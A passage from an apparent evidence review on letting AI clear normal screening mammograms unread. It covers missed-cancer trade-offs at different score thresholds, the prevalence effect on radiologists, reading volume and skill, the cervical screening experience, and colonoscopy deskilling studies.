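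- The caseload reduction rate is the share of scans that AI clears.
- The gross false omission rate is the share of cleared scans that have cancer, which is simply 100% minus the negative predictive value.
- The net false omission rate leaves out cancers that the radiologist had also missed, so it counts only those that clearing would lose.
- The adjusted net false omission rate then subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists find on the remaining scans because AI has removed the others.

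At a Mirai score cutoff of 0.05, AI would clear 41,127 scans, reducing radiologists' caseload by 36%. Of the cleared scans, 49 had cancer, a gross miss rate of 0.12%. Radiologists had already missed 19 of these cancers in ordinary practice, so clearing the scans would miss the other 30, a net rate of 0.07%. The scans left for radiologists included 129 cancers they had originally missed. If they now found 30% of those, or about 39, the service would miss about nine fewer cancers overall.

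| | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Scans cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers lost that radiologists had found | 30 | 141 |
| Cancers radiologists had missed on the remaining scans | 129 | 66 |
| Change in missed cancers if they now find 30% of those | about 9 fewer | 121 more |
| Recalls avoided in women without cancer | 2,444 | 5,803 |

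Bernstein and colleagues stress that the 30% is hypothetical, and the conclusion about the lower threshold depends on it. Unless radiologists found at least 23% of the cancers they used to miss, the service would miss more cancers than before. If they found only 10%, it would miss 17 more.

At the higher threshold, better reading could not make up for the cancers missed in the scans AI cleared. Even if radiologists found all 66 of the cancers they had missed on the remaining scans, the service would still find 75 fewer cancers overall. In these data, the loss becomes impossible to make up once AI clears about 60% of scans.

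The higher threshold is nevertheless the "mathematically optimal" one by a common statistical rule, Youden's J, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. The rule gives a percentage point of each the same weight. Here, a point of sensitivity is about nine cancers and a point of specificity is about 1,130 normal scans, so following the rule means accepting one more cancer on a cleared scan to spare radiologists from reading about 131 normal ones. A service should decide openly whether to accept that trade-off.

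Bernstein and colleagues suggest that regulators could set the threshold where the adjusted rate is zero, after running the AI on local scans and testing how well radiologists read at different thresholds. This is sensible, provided that clearing is credited only with the extra cancers it helps radiologists find. Córdoba's radiologists found 41 more cancers on the scans they read with AI, more than enough to offset the 11 lost. But much of that gain may have come from the AI's help with each image, which they could have had while still reading every scan. Until someone measures the effect of clearing by itself, the net rate is safer to use.

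Thresholds also do not transfer between products. Clearing about 70% of scans with Mirai would have missed 17% of the cancers that the American radiologists found. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system*, tested an earlier version of Vara's software on about a million Norwegian scans. Clearing the same share with that software would have missed 1.8% of the cancers found at screening. The two screening services differ in many ways, including Norway's use of two readers for each scan, but the software probably accounts for much of the gap.

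### The interval cancers nobody has counted

The Norwegian records also contain 1,812 interval cancers, 625 of them in women whose scans were in the lowest-scoring 70%. Two radiologists had read each of those 625 women's scans without finding the cancer, so clearing would not have caused these misses. Adding the 107 cancers that screening found in the low-scoring group gives 732, or about one for every 970 scans cleared. A woman whose scan is cleared would want to know that combined rate. A service deciding whether to stop reading these scans would look first at the 107 cancers, because radiologists found them and clearing would have missed them.

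Not all of the 107 cancers were subtle, as both radiologists had given 12 of them a score of at least 3 out of 5, meaning intermediate suspicion or higher. Most of the 107 were invasive, with a typical diameter of 10 mm, compared with 13 mm among the cancers that the AI rated most suspicious. The harm from a delay would depend on how fast such tumours grow before the next screen, which cannot be learned from the records of women who were treated promptly.

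There is much less evidence for tomosynthesis. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* examined 46 interval cancers using an AI model with the same low-risk band as in Córdoba, 1 to 7. The model scored 19 of the scans (41%) within that band, so a service using the Córdoba threshold would have cleared them. It scored the other 27 higher, but marked the wrong place on 11 of them.

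The missing evidence has to come from following women whose low-scoring scans go unread, at least until their next screen. MASAI counted interval cancers, but a radiologist read every scan. Its first author, Jessie Gommers, said in comments published by ecancer that the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. When the Córdoba results appeared, Transpara's approvals did not cover autonomous use. Vara's certification in September 2026 has since made it easier to run larger studies of AI clearing scans on its own.

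Even a large trial might not settle the matter by counting interval cancers alone. If all 107 of the Norwegian cancers had been diagnosed before the next screen, interval cancers would have risen by only 6%. MASAI, with about 106,000 women, could not rule out a rise of 18%. Reliably detecting a 6% rise would take more than two million women in each group. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by looking up the AI score of the last screening mammogram before each interval cancer and recording how advanced the cancer was at diagnosis.

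To show how AI clearing affects radiologists' skill, a trial would also have to assign whole screening centres, rather than individual women, to AI clearing. Radiologists at those centres would stop reading low-scoring scans, and researchers could test how well they read without AI before the change and again a year or two later.

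## How do readers behave when most normal scans are gone from their list?

Radiologists who read a list with a higher proportion of cancers tend to call more scans abnormal. They find more of the cancers and recall more healthy women. The change is large in experiments where half the scans show cancer, but clearing normal scans would alter a screening list much less. If AI removed 64% of scans, as in the Córdoba trial, about 98% of the rest would still be normal.

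### The prevalence effect

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It affects students looking for a letter on a screen, airport staff looking for weapons in luggage and laboratory staff checking cervical slides. Making the target rare can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). When targets are common, people miss them less often but raise more false alarms.

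When targets become rare, people seem to want more evidence before they call something a target and to give up searching sooner. Both habits are reasonable in daily life, where someone who thinks she has seen something very rare is probably wrong.

A radiologist who calls more scans abnormal has not necessarily become better at reading them. Suppose she rates her suspicion of each scan from 0 to 100 and recalls every woman whose scan scores above 60. If she lowers her cutoff to 40, she will find more cancers and recall more healthy women, but her ratings will be no more accurate. Her ability has improved only if her ratings separate the cancers from the normal scans more clearly.

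Signal detection theory measures these two things separately. It calls the cutoff the criterion and the separation d′ ("d-prime"). Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the formulas, in which z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve and the false alarm rate is 100% minus specificity:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false alarm rate)

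criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false alarm rate)]

A d′ of 0 means guessing. A positive criterion means a leaning towards "normal", and a negative one a leaning towards "abnormal".

Caruso's team pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence moved the criterion towards "normal" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on d′. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The shifts were largest in the smallest studies, so the true average may be lower.

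### Fifty cancers hidden in routine lists

Most of this research took place in laboratories, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested radiologists during their ordinary work at an American hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms into the screening lists under invented names, 50 with cancer and 50 without. One of 14 radiologists read each case, believing it belonged to a real patient. The extra cases raised the share of scans showing cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a test session of about three hours, where half the scans showed cancer.

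The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their routine lists and 12% of the same cancers in the test session. Of the 15 cancers that colleagues had missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the test session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. False alarms rose from 20% to 27%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The test session differed from the clinic in more than prevalence. Calling a scan abnormal in the test had no consequences for a patient, so the radiologists may have felt freer to do it. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. This addresses the suspicion that the radiologists were careless in the clinic, but they may still have been reluctant to recall a healthy woman. An experiment that varied only prevalence would be hard to design. Radiologists would notice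 at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal scans.

A second reader gives only partial protection, because low prevalence makes both readers more likely to miss disease. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of them, and majority votes by groups of seven missed slightly more. Breast screening is better protected, because most double-reading services send a scan to arbitration if even one reader finds it suspicious.

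### A list that was half cancers

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish study of how screening radiologists read when cancer is much more common than usual on their list. Three radiologists double-read the mammograms of 758 women, half of whom had received a cancer diagnosis within two years, and held consensus discussions. They did this first without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. The researchers compared the results with the decisions that other radiologists had made when the women came for screening.

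The formulas above give d′ and the criterion for both mammography studies:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American study, routine lists | 70% | 80% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| American study, test session | 88% | 73% | 1.8 | −0.3 |
| Swedish study, original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Swedish study, half cancers, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Swedish study, half cancers, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

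In both studies, readers were more willing to call a scan abnormal when half the scans showed cancer. The Swedish readers found 75 more cancers than the original radiologists had, but they also wanted to recall 124 of the 379 healthy women, compared with six in the original screening.

The study readers' d′ was also much lower, so they were worse at telling cancers from normal scans. This is probably because, unlike the original radiologists, they could not see a woman's earlier mammograms, her biopsy history or any symptoms she had mentioned. Some of their false alarms may therefore be due to missing information rather than high prevalence.

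Nobody told the readers how many of the women had cancer. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually realised that the share with cancer was high and subconsciously adjusted. The readers may also have guessed this from the start, since two of the three were Al-Bazzaz and Janicijevic, and research sets usually contain many cancers.

Adding AI moved the readers part of the way back towards the specificity of radiologists in ordinary screening, which the software's cutoff matched. They recalled fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers. If a service cleared scans and also showed AI results on the rest, the higher proportion of cancers among the remaining scans would therefore encourage its radiologists to recall more women, while the AI results would move them towards whatever cutoff the manufacturer or the service had chosen.

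### From 7 to 20 cancers per 1,000

Half the scans in the Swedish study were cancers, a higher share than any screening service would give its radiologists. Suppose 7 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer and AI clears 640 of the 1,000 scans without missing a cancer. The remaining 360 scans include all seven cancers, or about 20 per 1,000. For half the remaining scans to be cancers, AI would have to clear 986 of the 1,000 without missing one.

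The Córdoba results fit this calculation. The two reading strategies together found about 8 cancers per 1,000 women overall and about 21 per 1,000 among the scans that the AI did not clear. A less accurate AI raises the prevalence of cancer on the list by less, because it clears more of the cancers. In the American records that Bernstein and colleagues analysed, clearing 63% of scans with the Mirai model would have raised prevalence from 7.6 to 17 per 1,000.

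Jeremy Wolfe, the Harvard psychologist who worked on the hidden-cases study, made the same point in a 2025 editorial. Hall (2025) reports in *Mammography Study* that he calculated that removing half the scans in a North American service would only double cancer prevalence, from 0.4% to 0.8%. Wolfe wondered whether radiologists would still behave as if it had risen much further.

If readers responded only to the actual rise in prevalence, from 0.7% to 2%, the effect would probably be small. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew roughly in line with the percentage-point gap between two prevalence levels, and this rise is less than 3% as large as one from 0.7% to 50%. But every gap they studied was at least 25 points wide, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%, so the pattern may not hold for such a small change.

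Signal detection theory suggests a larger shift, because the ideal criterion depends on the logarithm of the odds that a scan shows cancer. Clearing normal scans would nearly triple those odds, from 1:142 to about 1:49, which is about a fifth of the way to the Swedish study's even odds on a logarithmic scale. If the radiologists in the hidden-cases study had responded this way to a near-tripling of the odds, their miss rate would have fallen from 30% to roughly 26%.

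Even this more generous estimate is too low to support some arguments for clearing scans. If Mirai cleared 36% of scans, radiologists would have to find at least 23% of the cancers they used to miss on the remaining scans, or the service would miss more cancers overall. Clearing that share would raise prevalence among the remaining scans only from 7.6 to 11 per 1,000. By the same rough method, that increase would lead radiologists to find about 5% of those missed cancers. They might also read better because they had fewer scans to get through, or look harder because they knew the AI had not cleared the scan in front of them, but those effects would have to account for most of the 23%.

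A service can also make its readers more willing to say "abnormal" without leaving any scans unread. Epping's team tested this on a platform where people are paid to label medical images. One in five of the blood cells to be labelled was cancerous, and the platform mixed in practice images with feedback on each answer. When half the practice images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the other images. Nobody has shown that this works for screening radiologists, but it is easier to try than having AI clear normal scans.

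The prevalence effect makes people who read the low-scoring scans more likely to miss a cancer, because cancers are so rare among those scans. In Córdoba, about one cleared scan in 1,800 had a cancer that either strategy found. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to become less sensitive when reading such a list. This would affect services that give low-scoring scans to a single reader, and anyone who re-reads cleared scans to check the AI.

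### What readers expect to find

Wolfe's question matters because radiologists might not notice that cancer had become more common on their lists. At 20 cancers per 1,000 scans, a session of 50 scans would include one cancer on average, up from one every three sessions. What readers knew about the AI would probably influence them more than how often they saw cancer.

The blood-cell experiments by Lyu and colleagues support this. People shifted their criterion when they were told after each image whether they had been right, but hardly at all when they had neither this feedback nor prior knowledge of the prevalence. Experts shifted too, though less than novices. One group of 12 novices worked with feedback until cancerous cells became rare, then without feedback on a set in which half the cells were cancerous. They kept favouring "normal" through all 120 images of the second set. Radiologists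 get no immediate feedback on most of the scans they pass, so their old habits could persist in the same way.

Radiologists' expectations can also change how they read the same scans. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* uses data from two studies in which 22 radiologists examined 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. The researchers told them in advance that 9, 15 or 22 of the X-rays were abnormal. When told to expect 22, the radiologists spent 17 to 18 seconds on each normal X-ray, compared with 8 to 10 seconds when told to expect 9. In a similar experiment reported by Diagnostic Imaging, radiologists moved their eyes more when they expected more lesions, but their findings did not change.

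Littlefair and Mello-Thoms (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, asked 33 radiologists to look for lung nodules on the same 47 chest X-rays under different descriptions of the patients. The radiologists raised more false alarms when they believed the patients had a history of cancer than when they believed the patients were visa applicants, but they did not find a significantly larger share of the nodules. The set contained only ten nodules, so the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in detection.

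Readers can also make errors when the mix of cases isn't what they expected. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 members of the public classify images of galaxies that an AI had passed on to them. People made more mistakes on the more common type of galaxy when it dominated the set, the opposite of what the prevalence effect predicts. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants had expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves when the same answer kept coming up. A radiologist who believes that AI has left her only the suspicious scans, and then sees 49 normal ones for every cancer, might similarly doubt herself and recall healthy women. Sorting galaxies is very different from reading mammograms, but the experiment gives some reason to tell radiologists how common cancer is on their new list.

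### More recalls from fewer scans

Total recalls could fall even if radiologists recall more women from the scans they still read, because women whose scans the AI clears are not recalled. Sossavi and colleagues found 11% fewer recalls in triage studies, with detection about the same. Some estimates, such as the 15% fall that Eisemann and colleagues calculated for Germany, reuse decisions that radiologists made while reading full lists, so they leave out any change in how radiologists would read a shorter list with a higher share of abnormal scans.

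In the American records, radiologists had recalled 9,176 women who did not have cancer. If Mirai had cleared 63% of scans, 4,741 of those recalls would have been avoided. On the remaining scans, the radiologists had recalled 11% of the healthy women. They could have doubled that rate without making more needless recalls overall than they did without Mirai.

In Córdoba, recalls on the remaining scans rose enough to increase total recalls. The AI strategy could not recall anyone whose scan the AI had cleared, so the extra recalls on the remaining scans must have exceeded the net rise of about 220. The radiologists had both a list with a higher share of cancers and AI support, so the trial cannot separate the two effects. Clearing by itself may raise both sensitivity and recalls on the remaining scans in the short term, though sensitivity would probably rise by less than in Córdoba.

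## How much routine reading do clinicians need to gain and keep their skill?

Radiologists who read more mammograms recall fewer healthy women than colleagues who read fewer, and find about as many cancers per 1,000 women. Routine practice therefore seems to matter most for recognising a normal breast. If so, a radiologist who lost much of that practice to AI would be more likely to raise false alarms than to miss cancers. But the evidence comes from comparing busy readers with less busy ones, and services may give more scans to their best readers.

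### Where the official minimums came from

England's screening programme requires each reader to examine 5,000 mammograms a year, of which up to 1,000 can come from women with symptoms. Australia requires 2,000 a year. The American minimum is 960 in two years, or 480 a year.

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* (2021) reports that the English figure began as expert opinion, with little basis in research. In 2005, more than a decade after Congress passed the US mammography law, the Institute of Medicine was still calling for research on reading volume and accuracy.

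Readers who just meet the two minimums get very different amounts of practice at seeing cancer. At 7 cancers per 1,000 scans, a reader at the English minimum has about 35 cancers a year among her scans. *Optimizing Breast Cancer Screening Programs* (Rosenberg and Seidenwurm, 2019) gives the usual rate in screening as three to five per 1,000. At four per 1,000, an American who reads 480 screening mammograms a year would have about two cancers among them, and roughly one such reader in seven would have none in a given year. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm suggest that minimums should also specify a number of cancers detected, which readers could partly meet with practice sets containing extra cancers.

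A minimum reading volume can also help check readers' performance, even if it does nothing for their skill. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* calculates that a radiologist must read about 2,770 screening mammograms a year for anyone to be 95% confident that she meets American benchmarks, but the average American reader examined 1,777.

### Fewer false alarms, about as many cancers

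The English study used the records of 759 readers, who examined 6.1 million women's mammograms between 2014 and 2017. It counted only their decisions as first reader, since a second reader can often see what the first one decided. A statistical model gave these averages:

| Mammograms read per year | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women the reader wanted to recall | 5.8% | 5.3% | 4.5% |
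| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.7 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 12.9% | 14.4% | 17.0% |

Solveig Roth Hoff and colleagues found much the same in 2.4 million readings by 121 radiologists in Norway. RSNA's *Research Shows Connection Between Radiology Reading Volume and False-Positive Rates in Mammography* reports that the false alarm rate fell from 5.3% among radiologists reading 100 mammograms a year to 4% among those reading 4,000. Sensitivity stayed between 87% and 90% up to 10,000 a year. Above that, sensitivity fell, which Hoff thinks may be due to fatigue. Few Norwegian radiologists read that many, and the English study found no such decline.

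In the United States, Diana Buist and colleagues studied 120 radiologists and 783,965 screening mammograms. Group Health Research Institute's *Time to raise how many mammograms radiologists must read?* (2011) reports that high-volume readers raised fewer false alarms without missing more cancers. Buist's team estimated that an annual minimum of 1,000 screening mammograms would spare more than 71,000 American women a year from needless tests, and a minimum of 1,500 would spare more than 117,000. But 38% of the radiologists read fewer than 1,500 mammograms a year, so a higher minimum could push many of them to stop reading mammograms.

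A radiologist who finds the same share of cancers with fewer false alarms has a higher d′, not just a stricter criterion. In Norway, the false alarm rate was 6.7% among radiologists who had done 500 readings and 3.6% among those who had done 20,000. At a sensitivity of about 88%, those rates correspond to d′ values of roughly 2.7 and 3.0.

Other studies have had mixed results on how much reading volume matters. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* cites eight studies that found no link between volume and sensitivity and five in which busier readers had higher sensitivity. For specificity, five found no link, five found busier readers did better, and one found they did worse. A Spanish study, *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, found no difference in accuracy between routine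 readers above and below 5,000 mammograms a year. Radiologists who did not routinely read mammograms had similar sensitivity but lower specificity.

The evidence on sensitivity is weaker than the large totals suggest, because cancers are rare. A radiologist with two cancers a year on her list could be missing a third of cancers without anyone being able to tell. One result in the English study hints that busier readers miss fewer. For every 1,000 women, the other reader caught 0.97 cancers that a first reader at 2,000 scans a year had passed as normal, compared with 0.46 for a first reader at 15,000 a year. But these figures also depend on how good the other reader is and whose opinion prevails in arbitration. If busy readers missed half a cancer fewer per 1,000 women, they should also have found about half a cancer more, and they did not.

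### Does practice make the difference?

*Optimum screening mammography reading volumes* offers three explanations for the lower recall rates of busy readers. Practice may improve their judgement. Centres may give more work to readers who already recall few healthy women. Or busy readers may work in longer sessions, and there is some evidence that specificity improves as a session goes on. The study had no data on readers' years of experience, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

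Buist's team compared each radiologist's volume in one year with her accuracy in the next. But a naturally good reader would be accurate in both years and might also read many scans in both, so talent could explain a link between the two. Norway's figures on accumulated readings are somewhat stronger evidence of learning, because each radiologist's total rises as she works. However, weaker readers may have quit early, leaving better ones among the most experienced.

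Reading volume also explains little of the difference in performance between readers, according to Buist in *US and International Variation in Volume and Performance Measures*. The mix of work mattered more. Radiologists who spent more of their time on screening, and less on women with symptoms or suspicious findings, had lower sensitivity and fewer false alarms.

Experience may not fully protect radiologists' accuracy when they read fewer scans. In a test-set study that the English researchers cite, years of experience did not make up for reading fewer than 1,000 mammograms a year. If that holds more widely, a service could not count on its senior radiologists to stay accurate after AI had cut their lists to a few hundred scans. None of these studies tested this directly by following the same radiologists as their volume fell.

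### Seeing the same cancers but far fewer normal scans

Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, and AI then clears 65% of them without missing any cancers. Her year would change like this:

| | Before clearing | After clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read | 5,000 | 1,750 |
| Cancers per 1,000 scans | 7 | 20 |
| Cancers on her list | 35 | 35 |
| Normal scans on her list | 4,965 | 1,715 |

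When AI clears normal mammograms, a radiologist reads about two-thirds fewer normal scans but sees almost as many cancers. She therefore loses much of her practice only if her skill depends on how many normal scans she reads, rather than on how many cancers she sees.

The volume studies suggest that readers gain at least part of their skill from normal scans. Busy and less busy readers differ mainly in false alarms, and Hoff attributes the improvement to a growing ability to recognise normal mammograms. This is plausible because expert radiologists seem to notice departures from a mental picture of a normal image rather than search each scan systematically, according to *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example*, and a reader needs to have seen many normal breasts to build that picture. Breast radiologists interviewed for *Social networks and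 expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* stressed the importance of finding a cancer among a wide range of normal appearances. One said that academic training does not normally teach people to read normal cases.

In the English results, clinicians who read 2,000 mammograms a year wanted to recall 5.8% of women, compared with 5.3% for those who read 5,000. If practice explained the whole difference, cutting a reader's list from 5,000 to about 2,000 would lead to roughly five more recall requests per 1,000 women and no fewer cancers found. That is a modest increase, and arbitration would reject some of the extra requests. But England's low-volume readers saw an ordinary mix of scans, whereas AI clearing would leave a reader with the 1,715 normal scans that the software rated most suspicious.

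Losing the plainest scans may matter less than losing the same number of other scans. A radiologist probably learns more about where normal ends from a breast scan with an odd but harmless shadow than from another with nothing unusual in it. But a radiologist who sees only the odd scans could start to think of them as typical. That would be a particular problem if she later had to read everything again, or if she re-read cleared scans to check the AI.

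A service could also avoid the fall in volume by using fewer readers. If the AI cleared 65% of scans, the service could keep each reader at 5,000 scans a year by cutting the number of readers to about a third. Each would then see about 100 cancers and 4,900 normal scans a year. Individual skill might stay the same or improve, but the service would have far fewer readers available if it had to switch the AI off.

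### Practice with feedback

A radiologist may learn more from a scan if she finds out whether she read it correctly. She seldom finds out for scans she passes as normal, so most of the readings that AI clearing would remove give her little feedback. But she usually learns what happened to the women she recalls for more tests. AI clearing could prevent many needless recalls, which would be good for the women but would give radiologists fewer chances to learn which harmless features they had mistaken for signs of disease.

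Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014), in *Effect of Radiologists' Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, studied whether feedback affects performance among 96 American radiologists. In the United States, the radiologist who recalls a woman after screening sometimes also reads her follow-up images, and so quickly learns whether the suspicion was justified. Radiologists who did this for more than 50 of their own recalls a year had a sensitivity of 87.0%, compared with 81.1% for those who did it for 25 or fewer. Buist and colleagues took this as support for the idea that feedback improves screening.

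Their figures on false alarms make that doubtful. Radiologists who followed up more of their own recalls had a higher false-alarm rate (10.3% compared with 6.7%) and recalled more women for every cancer found (24.6 compared with 17.4). The figures give both groups a d′ of about 2.4, which means they were equally good at telling cancers from normal scans, but the group with more feedback recalled women more readily. Its members were also more likely to have specialist training and to spend much of their time on breast imaging.

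By contrast, the Spanish study linked feedback on recalled cases to higher specificity. Rosenberg and Seidenwurm suggest that readers may learn to find cancers and to avoid false alarms through separate processes. Consensus meetings and follow-up tests mostly concern women without cancer, so they would help readers avoid false alarms. To get better at finding cancers, readers would need good initial training, enough time per scan and, because cancers are rare, access to collections of known cancers. A service that uses AI to clear scans could provide such collections without restoring routine reading.

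### What trainees learn from normal films

The American requirement of 240 supervised mammograms is far below the roughly 20,000 readings over which Norwegian false alarm rates kept falling. In *How much practice is enough?*, Martin Pusic's group measured early learning more closely by having trainee paediatricians judge 234 sets of ankle X-rays as normal or abnormal. The trainees improved quickly at first and then more slowly, and were still improving at the end, when their cumulative sensitivity was only 60%.

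Boutis, Cano and colleagues (2016) point out that collections of teaching X-rays usually consist mostly of abnormal cases. Pusic's group tested whether the mix matters and found that emergency medicine trainees became better at recognising whichever type of image, normal or abnormal, they had mainly practised on.

van Geel, Kok and colleagues (2019), in *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, repeated the idea with 103 Dutch medical students who had no formal training in reading chest X-rays. Each student practised on 20 X-rays, learning the right answer after each, and watched a 23-minute lecture either before or after. For some students 30% of the practice X-rays were normal, and for others 70% were. After a five-minute break, everyone took the same test of 12 normal and eight abnormal X-rays. Averaged over both lecture orders, the results were:

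| | Practised on 30% normal | Practised on 70% normal |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal X-rays called abnormal | 97% | 89% |
| Normal X-rays called normal | 56% | 70% |
| Abnormal X-rays given the right diagnosis | 53% | 51% |

The mix of normal and abnormal practice images mainly changed how readily students called an X-ray abnormal. Their ability to tell abnormal X-rays from normal ones (d′) was about 2.0 after practice with few normal images and 1.8 after practice with many, a difference that means little with only eight abnormal X-rays in the test. Students who saw more disease in practice do not seem to have learned more about it, since they named the right diagnosis about as often as the others.

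Clearing chest X-rays could shift a trainee's mix of normal and abnormal scans within the range that van Geel and colleagues tested. At Leiden, trainees who never saw the cleared X-rays would work from a list that was about 40% normal instead of half. The experiment suggests that they would become slightly quicker to suspect disease. A trainee in breast screening would still see about 98% normal scans after clearing, so her likelier problem is too few scans of any kind. Neither conclusion is firm, because the students practised on 20 images and took the test minutes later. Radiology training takes years, and trainees can adjust how readily they call a scan abnormal once they see how common disease is in their hospital.

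### Eight residents and an AI tutor

AI might make up for lost routine cases by teaching trainees directly. Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), in *Upskilling or deskilling?*, tested AI support on eight radiology residents in Brescia, Italy, four in their first year and four in their third. The residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia from 0 to 18 on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with the AI's scores available on request, and 50 with its scores shown from the start.

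The residents asked for help in 70% of the cases where they had the choice. With AI, they made smaller errors and agreed with each other more closely. Their agreement rose from 0.67 without AI to 0.81 when they always saw its scores, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the study by Savardi and colleagues, when the AI's score for an X-ray was off by more than three points, the residents' scores were off by just under three on average. The researchers call this resilience, and the residents did not copy the worst mistakes in full. But senior radiologists had agreed beforehand that an error of more than two points was unacceptable, so the residents' average error on these X-rays was still too large.

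The experiment measured how well residents scored with AI available, not what they had learned from it. Measuring learning would require a later test without AI and a comparison group that had practised without it. All the X-rays also came from patients with COVID-19, and the residents graded how diseased the lungs looked, so the study has little bearing on whether trainees can learn to recognise a normal chest from fewer examples.

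### What happened when cervical screening stopped needing most slides

A change in cervical screening has already taken most routine slides away from the people who read them. For decades, laboratory staff called cytologists looked for abnormal cells on slides. Nearly all cervical cancers result from infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), so many countries now test each sample for the virus first. Cytologists then examine mainly the samples that test positive.

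Wales had earlier tried something closer to AI clearing. In October 2012 its laboratories began using software called FocalPoint to sort slides. According to *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh programme, staff had to check only about 20% of the slides that the software identified as negative before issuing a normal report. The review predicted that HPV testing would leave so few slides that the software might become obsolete.

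In Australia, the main effect of HPV testing was on jobs. *The early impacts of primary HPV cervical screening implementation in Australia* reports interviews with people working in pathology, who said that laboratories had to make most of their cytologists redundant. Staff were anxious for months beforehand. Then the government postponed the switch to HPV testing by seven months, and some laboratories had to hire or train cytologists to keep reading slides in the meantime. One interviewee who looked for experienced staff found that "there weren't that many out there". The new recruits had less experience, which made it harder to maintain quality.

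Cytologists left because they expected their work to disappear, and replacements were slow to train. Laboratories therefore ran short of skilled staff before individual cytologists had time to lose their skills. A radiology service could have the same problem if it announced that AI would soon clear most scans and then had to delay.

Turkey runs its HPV screening from only two national laboratories, in Ankara and Istanbul, with 32 staff between them. Each laboratory can process 30,000 samples a week, according to *Mega Hpv laboratories for cervical cancer control*. Concentrating the work in a few places can keep the remaining specialists busy, but in countries where many small laboratories share it, each may have too few slides to keep its staff in practice. *Is Primary HPV with Secondary p16/Ki67 Dual-Stain an Alternative HSIL-Risk Detection Strategy* warns that cytology could become less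 accurate in such countries as experienced staff dwindle, but this is a prediction rather than a measured decline.

Even a measured decline would be hard to attribute to lost practice. Cytologists who read slides after a positive HPV test know that the woman has the virus, and a larger share of their slides show disease than before. Both could make them more likely to call a slide abnormal, even if their skill had not changed.

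Cervical screening could also do without much of this skill because it had a better test. HPV testing protects women against invasive cancer more effectively than reading slides does, and nobody relies on cytologists to catch the infections it misses. AI that clears mammograms has no such advantage over radiologists because it uses the same images, and a service still needs people who can tell when the AI is wrong.

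## Do clinicians lose skill after working with AI?

In a Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths when working without AI than they had before they started using it. Colonoscopy studies in Norway and Japan found no such decline. No one appears to have published a similar before-and-after test of radiologists. The AI in the colonoscopy studies also helped doctors with examinations they still did themselves, whereas AI that clears normal scans reduces the number of scans clinicians read.

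### Poland: fewer adenomas on days without AI

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer, so endoscopists try to find and remove them early. The usual measure of how well an endoscopist searches is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. AI for colonoscopy analyses the live video and marks suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, the software switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done on days when the AI was off. The same 19 endoscopists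 did the procedures in both periods, and each had done more than 2,000 in their career.

The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after AI was introduced. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where a value below 1 means lower odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Some accounts overstate the strength of the study. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI and dependence, describes the colonoscopies as randomly assigned and concludes that AI substantially reduced physicians' ability. The date of a colonoscopy did determine whether AI was used, but only after the software was introduced. The 28.4% and 22.4% figures come from before and after its introduction, so anything else that changed between the two periods could explain the difference.

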